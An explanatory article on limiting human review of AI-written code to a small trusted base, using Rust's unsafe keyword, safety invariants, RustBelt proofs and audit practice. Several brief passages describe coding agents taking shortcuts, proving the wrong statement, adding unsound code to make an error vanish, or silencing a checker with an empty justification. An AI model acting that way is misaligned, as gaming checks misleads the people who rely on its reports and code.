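# Confining human review of AI-written code to a small trusted core: the case of Rust's unsafe boundary

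## What is a trusted base, and why review only part of AI-written code?

In computer security, a system's trusted base is all the code and tools whose failure can break a stated guarantee, whatever the rest of the system does. If a bank guarantees that no customer can read another customer's balance, the code that checks who is asking belongs to the trusted base. In some programming languages, the code that draws the bank's logo also belongs to it, although it shouldn't.

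The idea of a trusted base is more than fifty years old, and it has a new use now that AI systems write code faster than people can read it. People could mark the few places where a mistake would break an important guarantee, review those carefully, and leave the rest to an automatic check. The largest working trial of this approach is in Rust, a programming language whose `unsafe` keyword marks the places where the automatic check stops.

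### Where the idea comes from

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A panel of experts concluded that no commercial system could withstand a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run programs on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's remedy, a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a program to access data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, and the system must invoke it every time. It must also be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", with some assurance that the analysis is complete.

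The demand for smallness came from distrust of the alternative. Organisations then tested their computers by setting "tiger teams" to break in. A team that gets in has shown a flaw, but a team that fails has shown nothing, because it may simply have missed the way in. (No known team had failed so far, Anderson noted.)

The panel tried its requirements on GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. Anderson concluded that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. This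 rule covers unsafe code in Rust.

The US Defense Department turned these ideas into a grading scheme for computer systems, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or "Orange Book". It was first published on 15 August 1983 and became a department standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals*. The Orange Book used the term "Trusted Computing Base" for all the hardware, firmware and software critical to protection. Designers were to build the system so that nobody had to trust anything outside this base.

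The drafters deliberately made the term broader than Anderson's small mechanism because they also wanted to grade systems whose checking code was large or tangled. If a manufacturer had added security after building a system, the trusted base could cover most of the system. Evaluators could only test such a system, not analyse it, and it went into the lower grades. So every system that makes a guarantee has a trusted base, but making that base small is hard.

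### The argument for reviewing only part

Applied to code review, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Fix a property. It has to be precise enough for a machine to enforce. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, separates universal properties, which every program should have, from properties particular to one program, such as a rule that each voter votes only once. Language designers can build a universal property into the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, and every later program then benefits.
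2. Find the code that can break the property by itself.
3. Have competent people review that code.
4. Let the machine enforce the property everywhere else, and refuse to build any program that fails.

When people review only the trusted base, their work need not grow with the program. In a program of a million lines where 1% can break the property, reviewers read 10,000 lines. If an AI system then adds another million lines, all in the part that the machine checks, the reviewers still have 10,000 lines to read. This gives assurance about that one property only, and the program may still be wrong in every other respect.

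### Memory safety in Rust

Rust enforces memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. (The compiler also rules out data races, in which one part of a program changes data while another part is using it.) C and C++, the older languages for this kind of work, leave memory safety to the programmer. A C program can try to read the hundredth item of a ten-item list, or keep using memory after releasing it. The language doesn't define what happens in either case, which programmers call undefined behaviour. The program may crash, continue with corrupt data, or let an attacker take control. The code that handles the bank's logo is therefore part of the trusted base, because in C one write past the end of the image can change the variable that records who has logged in.

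Safe code is Rust code without the `unsafe` keyword, and the compiler checks all of it. Here is a fragment that it rejects:

```rust
let mut prices = vec![10, 20];
std::thread::spawn(move || println!("{prices:?}"));
prices.push(30);   // error: this thread no longer owns the list
```

The first line makes a list. The second starts a new thread, which runs alongside the original one, and moves the list there to be printed. Every value in Rust has one owner, so the original thread can no longer use the list after the move. The third line, in the original thread, is meant to add a price to the list. In many languages that line would compile, and one thread might then change the list while the other was printing it.

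The compiler finds the error by checking a few lines, yet the guarantee covers the whole program. *Local Reasoning for Global Properties* (Tratt, 2026) gives an example. Tratt had given up writing multi-threaded programs after too many obscure crashes, but converting a website builder to several threads in Rust took under five minutes, and the result ran correctly the first time. Tratt connects this with AI because current systems often write a good single function but struggle when the code depends on understanding the whole program. If that weakness lasts, a language that derives global guarantees from local checks would help where help is most needed.

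Unsafe code looks like this:

```rust
fn third(list: &[u8]) -> u8 {
    list[2]
}

fn third_unchecked(list: &[u8]) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *list.get_unchecked(2) }
}
```

Rust counts from zero, so both functions return the third item of a list. Given a list of two items, `third` stops the program with an error, because the compiler inserted a length check. `third_unchecked` skips the check and reads past the end of the list, which is undefined behaviour. The compiler accepts both functions but verifies nothing about the length in the second, so the programmer must ensure that the list has at least three items.

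Programmers need such an escape because the compiler cannot check some correct code, including code that communicates with hardware or calls a C library. *Unsafe Rust*, a chapter of the official Rust book, explains that the `unsafe` keyword allows five extra operations and leaves the other checks on. Partial review depends on the chapter's statement that "any errors related to memory safety must be within an unsafe block". The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's guide bars unsafe blocks from secure software except for a short list of justified uses.

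Rust programmers share code in packages called crates, and a program's dependencies are all the crates it uses, directly or through other crates. Unsafe code in a dependency can corrupt the whole program's memory, so it belongs to the trusted base even if the program's own authors have never read it. The compiler and any C libraries the program calls also belong to the trusted base. Klabnik points out in *Does unsafe undermine Rust's guarantees* that people who call a language "memory safe" tacitly set aside bugs in the language's implementation and in foreign code, and defends this habit partly on the ground that such bugs are rare.

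### More code than people can read

Nobody has measured AI's share of new code across the whole industry, but the figures from individual companies are high. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that the share of Google's new code generated by AI and approved by engineers reached 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. The same article cites a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking software, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their 2025 code. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) puts AI's share of Anthropic's new production code above 80%.

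Rust has grown especially fast. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (October 2026), Niko Matsakis quotes the Rust developer David Tolnay as saying that engineers at Meta had written twice as much in-house Rust so far that year as in the previous nine years combined. That count includes both human-written and AI-written code. Matsakis attributes part of the rise to coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks with little supervision, because they make it easier to try an unfamiliar language.

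AI can now change a single project's code faster than a person can read it. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), AI agents took 11 days to convert Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,000 lines, which would take a person almost 19 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day, without stopping to think.

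Fiona Fung, a manager at Anthropic, said in a podcast that "coding is no longer the bottleneck." Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*, summarised her remark along with the claim that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, provide the best evidence on where the bottleneck is now. They used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, to compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines added by 30% and the number of pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for review, by 23%. The estimated gain in finished work was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out a gain above 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more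 comments, and a larger share of changes went back for revision.

Chen and Stratton's estimate of a 30% rise is far below Anthropic's factor of eight. It averages over everyone at an adopting firm, including people who rarely use the tools, and it stops in March 2026. Even with a 30% rise, review was already holding firms back.

Surveys agree, though companies with a commercial interest paid for them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review the code those same agents had written. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings,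 and the verification bottleneck* cites another Sonar result, that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing it. Much of this code therefore already goes without a careful human reading, and partial review would at least let people choose which parts to read carefully.

### The case for Rust, and its limit

Matsakis, one of Rust's lead designers, argues that the language suits coding agents unusually well, though he acknowledges his obvious stake in the question. He argues partly from speed, since Rust gives fine control over how a program lays out its memory and agents have turned out to be good at the fiddly tuning that few people had mastered. His more important argument is that Rust's type system, the rules its compiler uses to decide which operations may apply to which data, makes agents' code more reliable.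 It constrains every run of the program and keeps the agent within bounds as it works, whereas a test tries only one case. Matsakis finds that an agent's code often looks fine in the first few tests and then fails the next in some bizarre way, because the agent had misunderstood the logic all along.

The trading firm Jane Street, which programs in OxCaml rather than Rust, similarly holds that tests are valuable but cannot cover everything a program might do, and that agents gain a great deal from guarantees that hold in every case. Both accounts are reports from practice, not controlled comparisons. Agents also do not yet use Rust especially well. In *RIIIR*, a conference talk from June 2026, Matsakis complained that they fail to make the best use of its idioms.

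Rust code that compiles can still be wrong. For example, a function that sends money to the wrong account can pass every check in the compiler. Greg Brockman of OpenAI called Rust a perfect language for agents because "if it compiles it's ~correct". Matsakis sees some truth in that but does not fully accept it, writing that type systems can show the absence of certain bugs "but not the presence of correctness".

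*'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) considers closing this gap by having agents prove mathematically that their code is correct, and asks who would write the statement to be proved. Agents are persistent but tend to take shortcuts, and a proof of the wrong statement is worth little. Some requirements cannot be stated formally, such as a rule that a warning must appear "in a prominent fashion". For these, Matsakis has the agent write a rationale and list the code and tests it relied on. A machine can check that the list is accurate, but a human or AI must still read the rationale.

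Most of this trouble doesn't arise with memory safety, because Rust's designers stated the property once for all programs. Memory safety is therefore a favourable test for partial review. If the scheme fails there, it is unlikely to work for properties that each project must define for itself.

### Three conditions

For the scheme to work, every operation that can break the property must be marked or sit in a component that people know they are trusting, such as the compiler. Reviewers who follow the scheme never open the unmarked files, so no human reads any operation that the marking misses.

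The marked part must also be small, measured by how much code a person has to read before reaching a verdict. That can be far more than the marked lines. The unsafe block in `third_unchecked` is one line long, but nobody can say whether it will cause harm without knowing the lengths of the lists that the rest of the program passes to the function.

People must also be able to judge, for good reasons, whether the marked part is correct for every input it can receive. What Anderson wrote about tiger teams also applies to code reviewers. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in an unsafe block has established little unless there is a clear statement of what the block must do and a way to show that no case was missed.

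## What exactly does the unsafe keyword mark, and how far must a reviewer read around it?

Rust's `unsafe` keyword marks operations for which the programmer, not the compiler, must rule out undefined behaviour. How much unmarked code a reviewer must also read depends on how the author arranged the code around those operations.

### The five operations

Cook, Delmas and colleagues, in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, list five operations that only unsafe code may perform:

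- Dereferencing a raw pointer, which means reading or writing memory at an address that the compiler does not track. Safe code may create and copy such an address but may not use it.
- Calling an unsafe function, such as `get_unchecked` or a function in a C library.
- Accessing a mutable static, a global variable that any part of the program can change, possibly from two threads at once.
- Implementing an unsafe trait. A trait is a set of functions that a type undertakes to provide, and an unsafe trait adds a promise that the compiler cannot check.
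- Reading a field of a union, a piece of memory that may hold any one of several types of data, with no record of which.

The Rust Project's reference manual adds two rarer uses of the keyword. One is declaring the functions of an external library, because a wrong description of a C function's arguments can lead to undefined behaviour. The other is applying certain attributes (instructions to the compiler) that carry their own conditions. Until Rust's 2024 edition, programmers could declare external functions without the keyword, so older code can contain an unmarked error in these declarations.

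Inside an unsafe block, the compiler still checks types, ownership and how long each reference stays usable. Wrapping the rejected `prices` example in an unsafe block would not help, because the original thread would still not own the list it had moved to another thread. As Cook and colleagues put it, "unsafe Rust is still Rust, not C". The reviewer of an unsafe block therefore only has to find the operations that Rust allows only in unsafe code and decide whether each one's conditions hold.

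### Obligations and claims

The keyword has two nearly opposite uses, which the Rust Project's *The unsafe keyword* describes as creating an obligation and discharging one. `unsafe` before a function definition means that callers must meet conditions the compiler does not check. These conditions are the function's safety contract, and its author should document them. `unsafe` before a block of code is the programmer's claim to have met the contracts of all the operations inside.

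Both uses appear in `Duration`, the standard library's type for a span of time, which stores whole seconds plus a remainder in nanoseconds. This is a simplified version of code in the Rust Project's *time.rs*:

```rust
/// Safety: `n` must be below one billion.
unsafe fn new_unchecked(n: u32) -> Nanoseconds { /* ... */ }

fn remainder(n: u32) -> Nanoseconds {
    if n < 1_000_000_000 {
        // SAFETY: the line above has just checked n.
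        unsafe { new_unchecked(n) }
    } else {
        panic!("too many nanoseconds")
    }
}
```

The comment on the first function states the obligation. The comment on the block in the second states that the obligation is met, and the evidence is an `if` in safe code. The compiler ignores both comments. If somebody changed `<` to `<=` in that safe code, the program would still compile, but the second comment would be false for exactly one number. The Rust Project's *Working with Unsafe* makes the same one-character change to an array lookup and calls the result the fundamental problem of safety: "it's non-local".

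The keyword has the same two uses with traits. The Rust Project's *Keyword unsafe* gives a simple example trait whose implementers promise that its `make_even` function returns an even number. An implementation for integers doubles the number, and the implementer writes `unsafe impl` to claim that the promise holds. The doubling is safe code, but an unsafe block elsewhere makes the compiler assume the result is never odd, so an arithmetic mistake in the doubling could cause undefined behaviour.

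Such a claim can be a single line with an empty body. Rust uses the `Send` trait for types that can safely move to another thread. Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* gives an example of unacceptable code in which a wrapper is declared `Send` in this way, whatever it contains. A reviewer who searched only for unsafe blocks would not find the declaration.

Programmers also have some freedom over whether to mark a function unsafe. `Vec`, the standard library's list type, has a function `set_len` that overwrites the recorded length of a list. Assigning a number to a field is a safe operation, so the compiler would accept the function without the keyword. The library's developers marked it anyway, with a contract that the new length must not exceed the list's capacity and that any newly included elements must already hold valid values. Without the mark, `set_len` would be unsound, meaning that a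 program written only in safe code could use it to cause undefined behaviour. *Pre-RFC*, a draft safety standard for Rust, criticizes this definition of soundness for giving programmers no practical rule for deciding which functions to mark.

### Facts the compiler relies on, and facts only people know

`set_len` needs a contract because other code in `Vec` relies on the length being right. In *Two Kinds of Invariants* (2018), Ralf Jung, who researches the formal foundations of Rust, sorts such facts by what relies on them. A validity invariant is a fact about a type that the compiler relies on. For example, a `bool` takes up one byte, which could hold 256 values, but only two are valid. The compiler uses one of the other 254 to represent "absent", so an optional `bool` also fits in one byte. A program that puts 7 in a `bool` has undefined behaviour immediately, even if it never reads the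 value again.

A safety invariant is a fact that unsafe code relies on and the type checker does not enforce. It must hold whenever safe code can access the value, but unsafe code may break it temporarily. When `Vec` moves its contents to larger storage, it updates the address first and then the capacity. The recorded capacity is wrong between those two steps, but this is harmless because no safe code runs until both are done.

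In the current source code, the limit on `Duration`'s nanosecond field is a validity invariant, although Cook and colleagues use it as their example of a safety invariant, a rule that the type system does not enforce. Their classification would be right if the field were an ordinary 32-bit number. But the Rust Project's *niche_types.rs* declares the range 0 to 999,999,999 to the compiler, and according to a comment there, a number outside that range causes undefined behaviour immediately, "as it violates the validity invariant".

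This distinction determines where a reviewer must look. Only unsafe code can create an invalid value, so a reviewer can check the nanosecond limit by checking that the number is in range at each call of `new_unchecked`. But safe code can break a safety invariant, and nothing goes wrong until an unsafe operation relies on that invariant, perhaps in another function and much later.

### One line of safe code

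The module below is a complete list of bytes, adapted from an example in *Working with Unsafe*. A module is a named section of a crate, and anything in it without the word `pub` is private. (The list never gives its memory back, which is wasteful, but Rust counts that as safe.)

```rust
mod bytes {
    pub struct Bytes {
        ptr: *mut u8, // address of the storage
        len: usize,   // slots filled so far
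        cap: usize,   // slots in the storage
    }

    impl Bytes {
        pub fn new(cap: usize) -> Bytes {
            let storage = vec![0u8; cap].leak();
            Bytes { ptr: storage.as_mut_ptr(), len: 0, cap }
        }

        pub fn push(&mut self, byte: u8) {
            assert!(self.len < self.cap, "no room left");
            unsafe { self.ptr.add(self.len).write(byte) }
            self.len += 1;
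        }

        pub fn make_room(&mut self) {
            self.cap += 1;
        }
    }
}
```

`new` obtains storage with the requested number of slots. `push` checks that a slot is free, writes the byte there and adds one to the length. The write is the only unsafe line, and its contract requires the slot to lie inside the storage. This requirement is met as long as `cap` never exceeds the number of slots `new` obtained, and that condition is the type's safety invariant.

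Suppose a program creates a list with four slots and pushes four bytes:

1. `len` and `cap` are now both 4. Another `push` would stop the program with an error, which is the correct result.
2. The program calls `make_room` instead. `cap` becomes 5, but the storage still has four slots.
3. The program calls `push`. The check compares 4 with 5 and passes. The unsafe line writes to a fifth slot, just past the end of the storage, where the program may be keeping something else.

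The compiler accepts `make_room`, and `push` has not changed since the list worked. Discussing a similar example in *The Scope of Unsafe*, Jung (2016) blames the safe function rather than the unsafe code, because anyone repairing the list would delete that function and leave the unsafe code alone. The function is harmful only because unsafe code depends on the fields it changes. To show this, Jung imagines a second type with the same three fields and the same function but no such unsafe code, where the function does no harm. The compiler cannot distinguish the two types because they differ only in what their fields mean, which only the programmers know.

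The official Rust book's statement that memory errors "must be within an unsafe block" therefore needs correcting. The bad write happens in the unsafe block, but the mistake is in `make_room`, a separate function with no `unsafe` keyword. According to Jung, even academic researchers had wrongly argued that checking the functions that contain unsafe code was enough to find bugs in types like `Vec`.

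### The module as the unit of review

Because `cap` is private, a reviewer doesn't have to read the whole program. Only code inside the `bytes` module, including any modules nested in it, can assign to `cap`. All other code has to use the public functions, so it can't break the invariant if those functions all preserve it. If `cap` were public, code in any crate could set it to a thousand, and a reviewer would have to read every program that uses the list. This is why Microsoft tells its Rust programmers that "soundness boundaries equal module boundaries".

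The module has 21 non-blank lines. Only one contains the `unsafe` keyword, but a reviewer has to read all 21. Functions that only read the fields are quick to review because they cannot corrupt them, but the reviewer still has to confirm that they only read. Making `make_room` private would remove the danger only if no public function called it, which the reviewer would also have to check.

If each of the 10,000 marked lines in the earlier million-line example sat alone in a 21-line module like this one, reviewers would have to read 210,000 lines instead of 10,000. Real modules often hold several marked lines, which lowers the number of lines read per marked line, but many are far longer than 21 lines, which can raise it. An author can greatly reduce the amount of code to review by moving unsafe code into short modules with private fields.

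Review is harder to confine to a small core in a library built mainly around unsafe code. Cook and colleagues count about 34,000 functions in Rust's standard library, of which roughly 7,500 are unsafe and another 3,000 are safe functions with unsafe code inside. Together these make up almost a third of the total, not counting the ordinary functions that share a module with them.

A team that calls in an expert only when a change touches the word `unsafe` would accept `make_room` without expert review. A programmer could add it without seeing the unsafe line in `push`, and so could a coding agent asked to make the "no room left" error go away.

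The Rust Project plans to let the compiler catch this case. Its *Stabilize Unsafe Fields* describes a feature that would let a programmer write `unsafe` in front of a field such as `cap`. Changing the field would then require an unsafe block, so `make_room` as written would not compile. The Project has accepted the design and has a preliminary version, but must still finish the supporting tools and documentation before ordinary users get the feature.

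At present, only programmers' discipline protects the field invariants that unsafe code relies on, and the design document for unsafe fields gives evidence that even experts are inconsistent. When it was written, the standard library's source documented the invariant on `Vec`'s capacity but not the one on its length. If a careful programmer puts an unsafe block around a risky assignment, the compiler discourages this by warning that the block is unnecessary.

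In the forum thread *Private unsafe fields are a poorly motivated feature*, one programmer argues that `Vec` is a poor example of why the feature is needed, because the rule linking its length to its storage is simple and anyone working in that module will remember it. That seems fair for the people who maintain `Vec`, but it is less convincing for a module that an agent wrote last week, whose invariants nobody has had time to memorise.

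### What to check inside the module

Once reviewers know which lines to read, they need rules for judging them. Xu (2025, revised 2026), in *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis*, sets out such rules, starting from the theorem that a program can have undefined behaviour only if it contains unsafe code and violates that code's safety contract. Xu compares the method to taint analysis, which security engineers use to follow untrusted data through a program. Each unsafe call is a source of risk, and the reviewer must make sure that the risk does not leave the function or module that contains it.

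For a function *f* that calls an unsafe function *u*, the rule is

*f* ∪ SC(*f*) ⊨ SC(*u*)

where SC stands for "safety contract" and ⊨ for "guarantees". The code of *f*, together with whatever *f* demands of its own callers, must guarantee everything that *u* demands. A safe function demands nothing of its callers beyond arguments of the right types, so its code has to do all the work. An unsafe function can pass part of the burden up to whoever calls it.

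Types with safety invariants need a little more. Every function that creates a value must create one that satisfies the invariant, and every function that changes a value may assume the invariant at the start and must leave it true at the end. Applied to the list of bytes:

- `new` sets `cap` to the number of slots it has just obtained, so the invariant holds.
- `push` may assume the invariant. Its check then ensures that the slot number is below `cap` and so inside the storage, which is what the write demands. It leaves `cap` alone.
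- `make_room` starts from a good list and ends with a bad one, so it fails. The author can delete it, or declare it unsafe with a contract that nobody could sensibly meet.

The reasoning works like mathematical induction. The invariant is true when the list is created, and each public call preserves it, so it is true at every later call, regardless of how many calls the program makes or in what order.

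Xu assumes that the compiler is sound, that every unsafe function has a contract that is the same for all callers, and that meeting this contract is enough to prevent undefined behaviour. He bases the assumptions about contracts on what he saw in real projects, particularly the standard library. If a crate's author never wrote the contracts down, a reviewer must first reconstruct them and may get them wrong. The theorem's proof is very short because one of its premises is Rust's guarantee that safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour. The theorem is therefore not evidence that the guarantee holds, though it gives reviewers a good way to organise their work.

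### Why separate reviews add up

A program can be unsafe even if a reviewer has checked every module with unsafe code and found each one sound. In 2015 Rust programmers found that two libraries that had each looked safe alone were unsafe together, a problem they named the Leakpocalypse. One, a threading library, lent data to a new thread and relied on a clean-up routine to wait for that thread to finish before the data went away. The other, for sharing data between several owners, let a program tie those owners in a loop, so that the clean-up never ran.

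The best answer to this worry is *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018), which gave the first formal, machine-checked safety proof for a realistic part of Rust. The usual way to prove a language safe assumes a fixed list of typing rules. That fails for Rust because each library with unsafe code in effect adds new rules. `Cell`, for example, lets a program change data through a shared reference, which the language otherwise forbids.

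So they gave every type a meaning, a precise statement of what must be true of a value of that type and what its holder may do with memory. For a mutex, a lock that lets one thread at a time use some data, the meaning is that either a thread has taken the lock and has the right to use the data, or the lock is free and the right stays with the lock. However its body is written, a library function meets its interface if, for all arguments that fit the meanings of their types, it runs without undefined behaviour and any result fits the meaning of its type.

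Write ⊢ *f* : *T* when the type checker accepts *f* as having type *T*, and ⊨ *f* : *T* when *f* behaves as the meaning of *T* requires. The proof then has three parts:

1. Each typing rule stays true with ⊨ in place of ⊢. One rule, for instance, is that if *f* turns an *A* into a *B*, and *x* is an *A*, then *f*(*x*) is a *B*. The rule holds whether the type checker approved *f* or a person proved by hand that *f* behaves properly. It follows that ⊢ *f* : *T* implies ⊨ *f* : *T*, so safe code that compiles always behaves as its type requires.
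2. If ⊨ holds for a whole program, no run of that program ever makes an invalid memory access or has a data race.
3. For each library with unsafe code, somebody proves ⊨ for its interface.

The team proved the first two parts once, for all programs. The third has to be proved for each new library, but only for that library. If all the code that the type checker has not approved is in libraries that meet their interfaces, the whole program is safe to run. A reviewer can then judge one module without knowing what code will call it or what other modules the program contains. The theorem also explains what went wrong in 2015, when the threading library relied on clean-up always running, which the meaning of Rust's types did not guarantee.

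Jung and colleagues carried out the third part for versions of several standard libraries, including `Cell`, `Mutex`, `RwLock` and the shared-ownership types `Rc` and `Arc`, and found a previously unknown bug. Rust was letting several threads share access to the contents of a locked mutex even when those contents were safe for only one thread at a time. The compiler infers from a type's fields whether threads may share it. In this case it inferred wrongly, and nothing in the library overrode the result, so a reviewer who read only the marked lines would have found nothing wrong.

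### What the theorem assumes

The proof is about λRust, a simplified language the team designed to capture ownership, borrowing and the lifetimes of references. In 2018 it left out traits, the clean-up that runs after an error stops a thread, and the automatic calling of destructors. Threads in λRust also saw each other's changes to shared data in one simple order, whereas the real `Arc` uses faster operations with weaker guarantees. The team translated the libraries into λRust and, in `Mutex`, replaced the operating system's lock with a simple one of their own. The proof would miss a mistake in the real source code that the translation did not reproduce. It would also miss a compiler bug, which can make the proof's conclusion false for a program that meets every condition.

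Several of these gaps matter because they concern features that had already caused soundness bugs. Still, work on the model exposed a real bug in the standard library, so the model is probably close to Rust in the ways that matter for unsafe code. The third part is the larger limit in practice. Most crates with unsafe code have no such proof and rely on a human reviewer's opinion in place of ⊨.

AI may reduce the labour of that part. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports an experiment with an agent named Aria on the RustBelt proofs for eight libraries, including `Vec`, which the 2018 version had not covered. The researchers deleted the proofs of 217 lemmas and asked Aria to write new ones, accepting each only if the proof checker did. Aria proved all 217, 73% of them on the first attempt. The hardest, which included the lemmas for copying and cleaning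 up `Arc`, took up to 13 retries. But people had already stated the lemmas, so the experiment did not test whether Aria could work out what a new library's types should mean.

### Ruling out unsafe code in a whole crate

Many crates need no unsafe code of their own. An author can put the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of such a crate's main file to make the compiler reject any unsafe block, function, trait or implementation in the crate. The compiler then also rejects a few attributes that can do damage without an unsafe block, such as `no_mangle`, which fixes a function's name in the finished program and so can make it collide with another. A programmer can override a weaker setting, `deny`, for a single function by writing `allow` above it. `forbid` permits no such exceptions, so a reviewer can check one line instead of searching the crate.

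The setting covers only that crate. A crate that forbids unsafe code can still use `Vec`, and a bug inside `Vec` can corrupt the crate's memory. Some macros can also get unsafe code past the setting. When Cargo, Rust's build tool, compiles a dependency downloaded from the public registry, it tells the compiler to suppress all checks of this kind so that a new warning in the dependency does not break the build. A reviewer who sees `forbid` in a dependency's source therefore cannot assume that their own compiler has enforced it.

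The setting works well with privacy within a project, because code in one crate cannot access the private fields of another. A team can put its unsafe code in a small crate and forbid unsafe code in all the others. If the `bytes` module were in its own crate, without `make_room`, a reviewer would have 18 lines to read, and no edit to safe code elsewhere in the project could make `push` write outside its storage.

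## How do people audit unsafe code in practice?

Suppose a team wants to use the 18-line `bytes` crate, the version without `make_room`, in a product that reads untrusted files. Somebody should first check that the crate's one unsafe line cannot cause undefined behaviour.

### One audit from start to finish

The auditor might proceed like this:

1. Find the unsafe code. A search for the word `unsafe` turns up one line, the write in `push`, and no unsafe functions or implementations.
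2. Read the safety comment, the note in which a programmer explains why an unsafe block is correct. This crate has none, so the auditor must reconstruct the argument.
3. List the contract of each unsafe operation. The line contains two. `add` moves an address forward by `len` bytes, and the result must stay within the same storage or point just past its end. `write` needs a slot that the program may write to, at an address with the right alignment. (Many types must start at a multiple of 4 or 8. A byte can go anywhere.)
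4. Trace who can break those conditions. They depend on the private fields `ptr`, `len` and `cap`. Only `new` and `push` set these, and both preserve the safety invariant.
5. Test. The auditor fills a four-slot list, checks that a fifth `push` stops the program, and tries a list with no slots at all. Running the same tests in Miri, an interpreter that detects many kinds of undefined behaviour, gives a further check.
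6. Record the verdict with the crate's version number, because the next version might bring `make_room` back.

### Good and bad safety comments

The author of `bytes` could have saved the auditor some work with a comment, but not with this one:

```rust
// SAFETY: len is always a valid index.
unsafe { self.ptr.add(self.len).write(byte) }
```

It asserts the conclusion without a reason, and it is false whenever the list is full. A better version has two parts:

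```rust
/// Invariant: `ptr` points to `cap` slots that nothing ever frees.
pub struct Bytes { /* ... */ }

// SAFETY: the assert gives len < cap, and ptr points to cap slots
// (see the invariant on Bytes), so this slot is inside the storage.
// Any address suits a u8.
unsafe { self.ptr.add(self.len).write(byte) }
```

An auditor can compare each clause with a line of code. The note on the type also warns anyone about to write `make_room`.

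*Unsafe code in Rust*, a guide for programmers working on Google's Fuchsia operating system, requires both kinds of comment. If an unsafe block relies on safe code elsewhere, the programmer must also leave a comment beside that safe code. Reviewers will probably reject unsafe code that relies on a third-party crate behaving correctly, and they never accept code that relies on the internal layout of such a crate's types.

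Even experts write incomplete safety comments. *Fearless Unsafe* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the standard library. `ManuallyDrop` wraps a value and switches off its automatic clean-up. Its unsafe function `take` moves the value out by calling `ptr::read`, which copies it and leaves the original in place. The comment inside `take` gives only one reason why this is safe, which is that a reference is always "valid for reads".

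That covers one of the three conditions in the safety section of `ptr::read`'s documentation. The other two, that the address is aligned and the memory holds a proper value, also follow from having a reference. But a different section contains a more dangerous condition. After the copy, two values may own the same memory, and if the program cleans up both, it releases that memory twice. `take` cannot prevent this, so its documentation makes the caller responsible for never using the wrapper again. The code is correct, but an auditor who checked only the comment would not have considered double release.

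Cui and colleagues compared the documentation of eight standard library functions that can lead to double release, and only the documentation for the `Box` function mentioned this risk explicitly. Such gaps matter because programmers use these functions often. Of 419 publicly catalogued Rust vulnerabilities up to January 2024, 198 came from misuse of unsafe code, and about 86% of those involved misuse of the standard library's unsafe functions.

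### Replacing free text with standard properties

No tool can reliably detect when a free-text comment omits a condition. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a fixed vocabulary of 21 basic "safety tags", each with a precise definition. `Align` means an address is correctly aligned for its type, `Init` means the memory holds valid values, and `Owning` means nothing else owns the value. Programmers can combine tags into one, such as `ValidPtr`, which stands for the conditions that make an address usable.

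The example below uses the notation in *RFMIG 20251027* (2025), a set of slides on the proposal:

```rust
#[safety::requires(ValidPtr, Align, Init)]
unsafe fn read_number(p: *const u32) -> u32 { /* ... */ }

fn first(list: &[u32]) -> u32 {
    assert!(!list.is_empty());
    unsafe {
        #[safety::checked(ValidPtr, Init, "the list has a first item")]
        read_number(list.as_ptr())
    }
}
```

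The researchers' checker, safety-tool, compares the tags at the call with those on the function and reports that nobody has dealt with `Align`. The programmer writing `first` can add `Align` to the checked tags, since list items are always aligned. If `first` were itself unsafe, the programmer could instead pass the requirement on to its callers. If a dependency update added a requirement to `read_number`, the compiler would still accept every existing call, but safety-tool would flag them all.

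It does not check whether the reasons are sound, though. A programmer or a coding agent can silence it by adding `Align` with the explanation "fine". The tags give the auditor a complete list of claims to check, as long as the tags on the called function are complete.

To check whether the standard library's contracts were complete, Rao and colleagues wrote a script that predicted from a function's name and arguments which requirements its documentation should state, then examined the mismatches by hand. One problem they found involved `Box`, which holds a value in memory obtained from an allocator, the component that manages memory. When a program finishes with a `Box`, the safe function `drop` must return the memory to the allocator it came from. `drop` doesn't check that the allocator is the right one, so every function that creates a `Box` has to guarantee it. `new_in` does, because it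 obtains the memory itself. `from_raw_in` accepts any address from its caller, and its documentation did not mention the requirement, so a caller could follow the documentation and still cause undefined behaviour. An auditor who read only `from_raw_in` would have seen it store an address and an allocator, which is harmless until `drop` runs.

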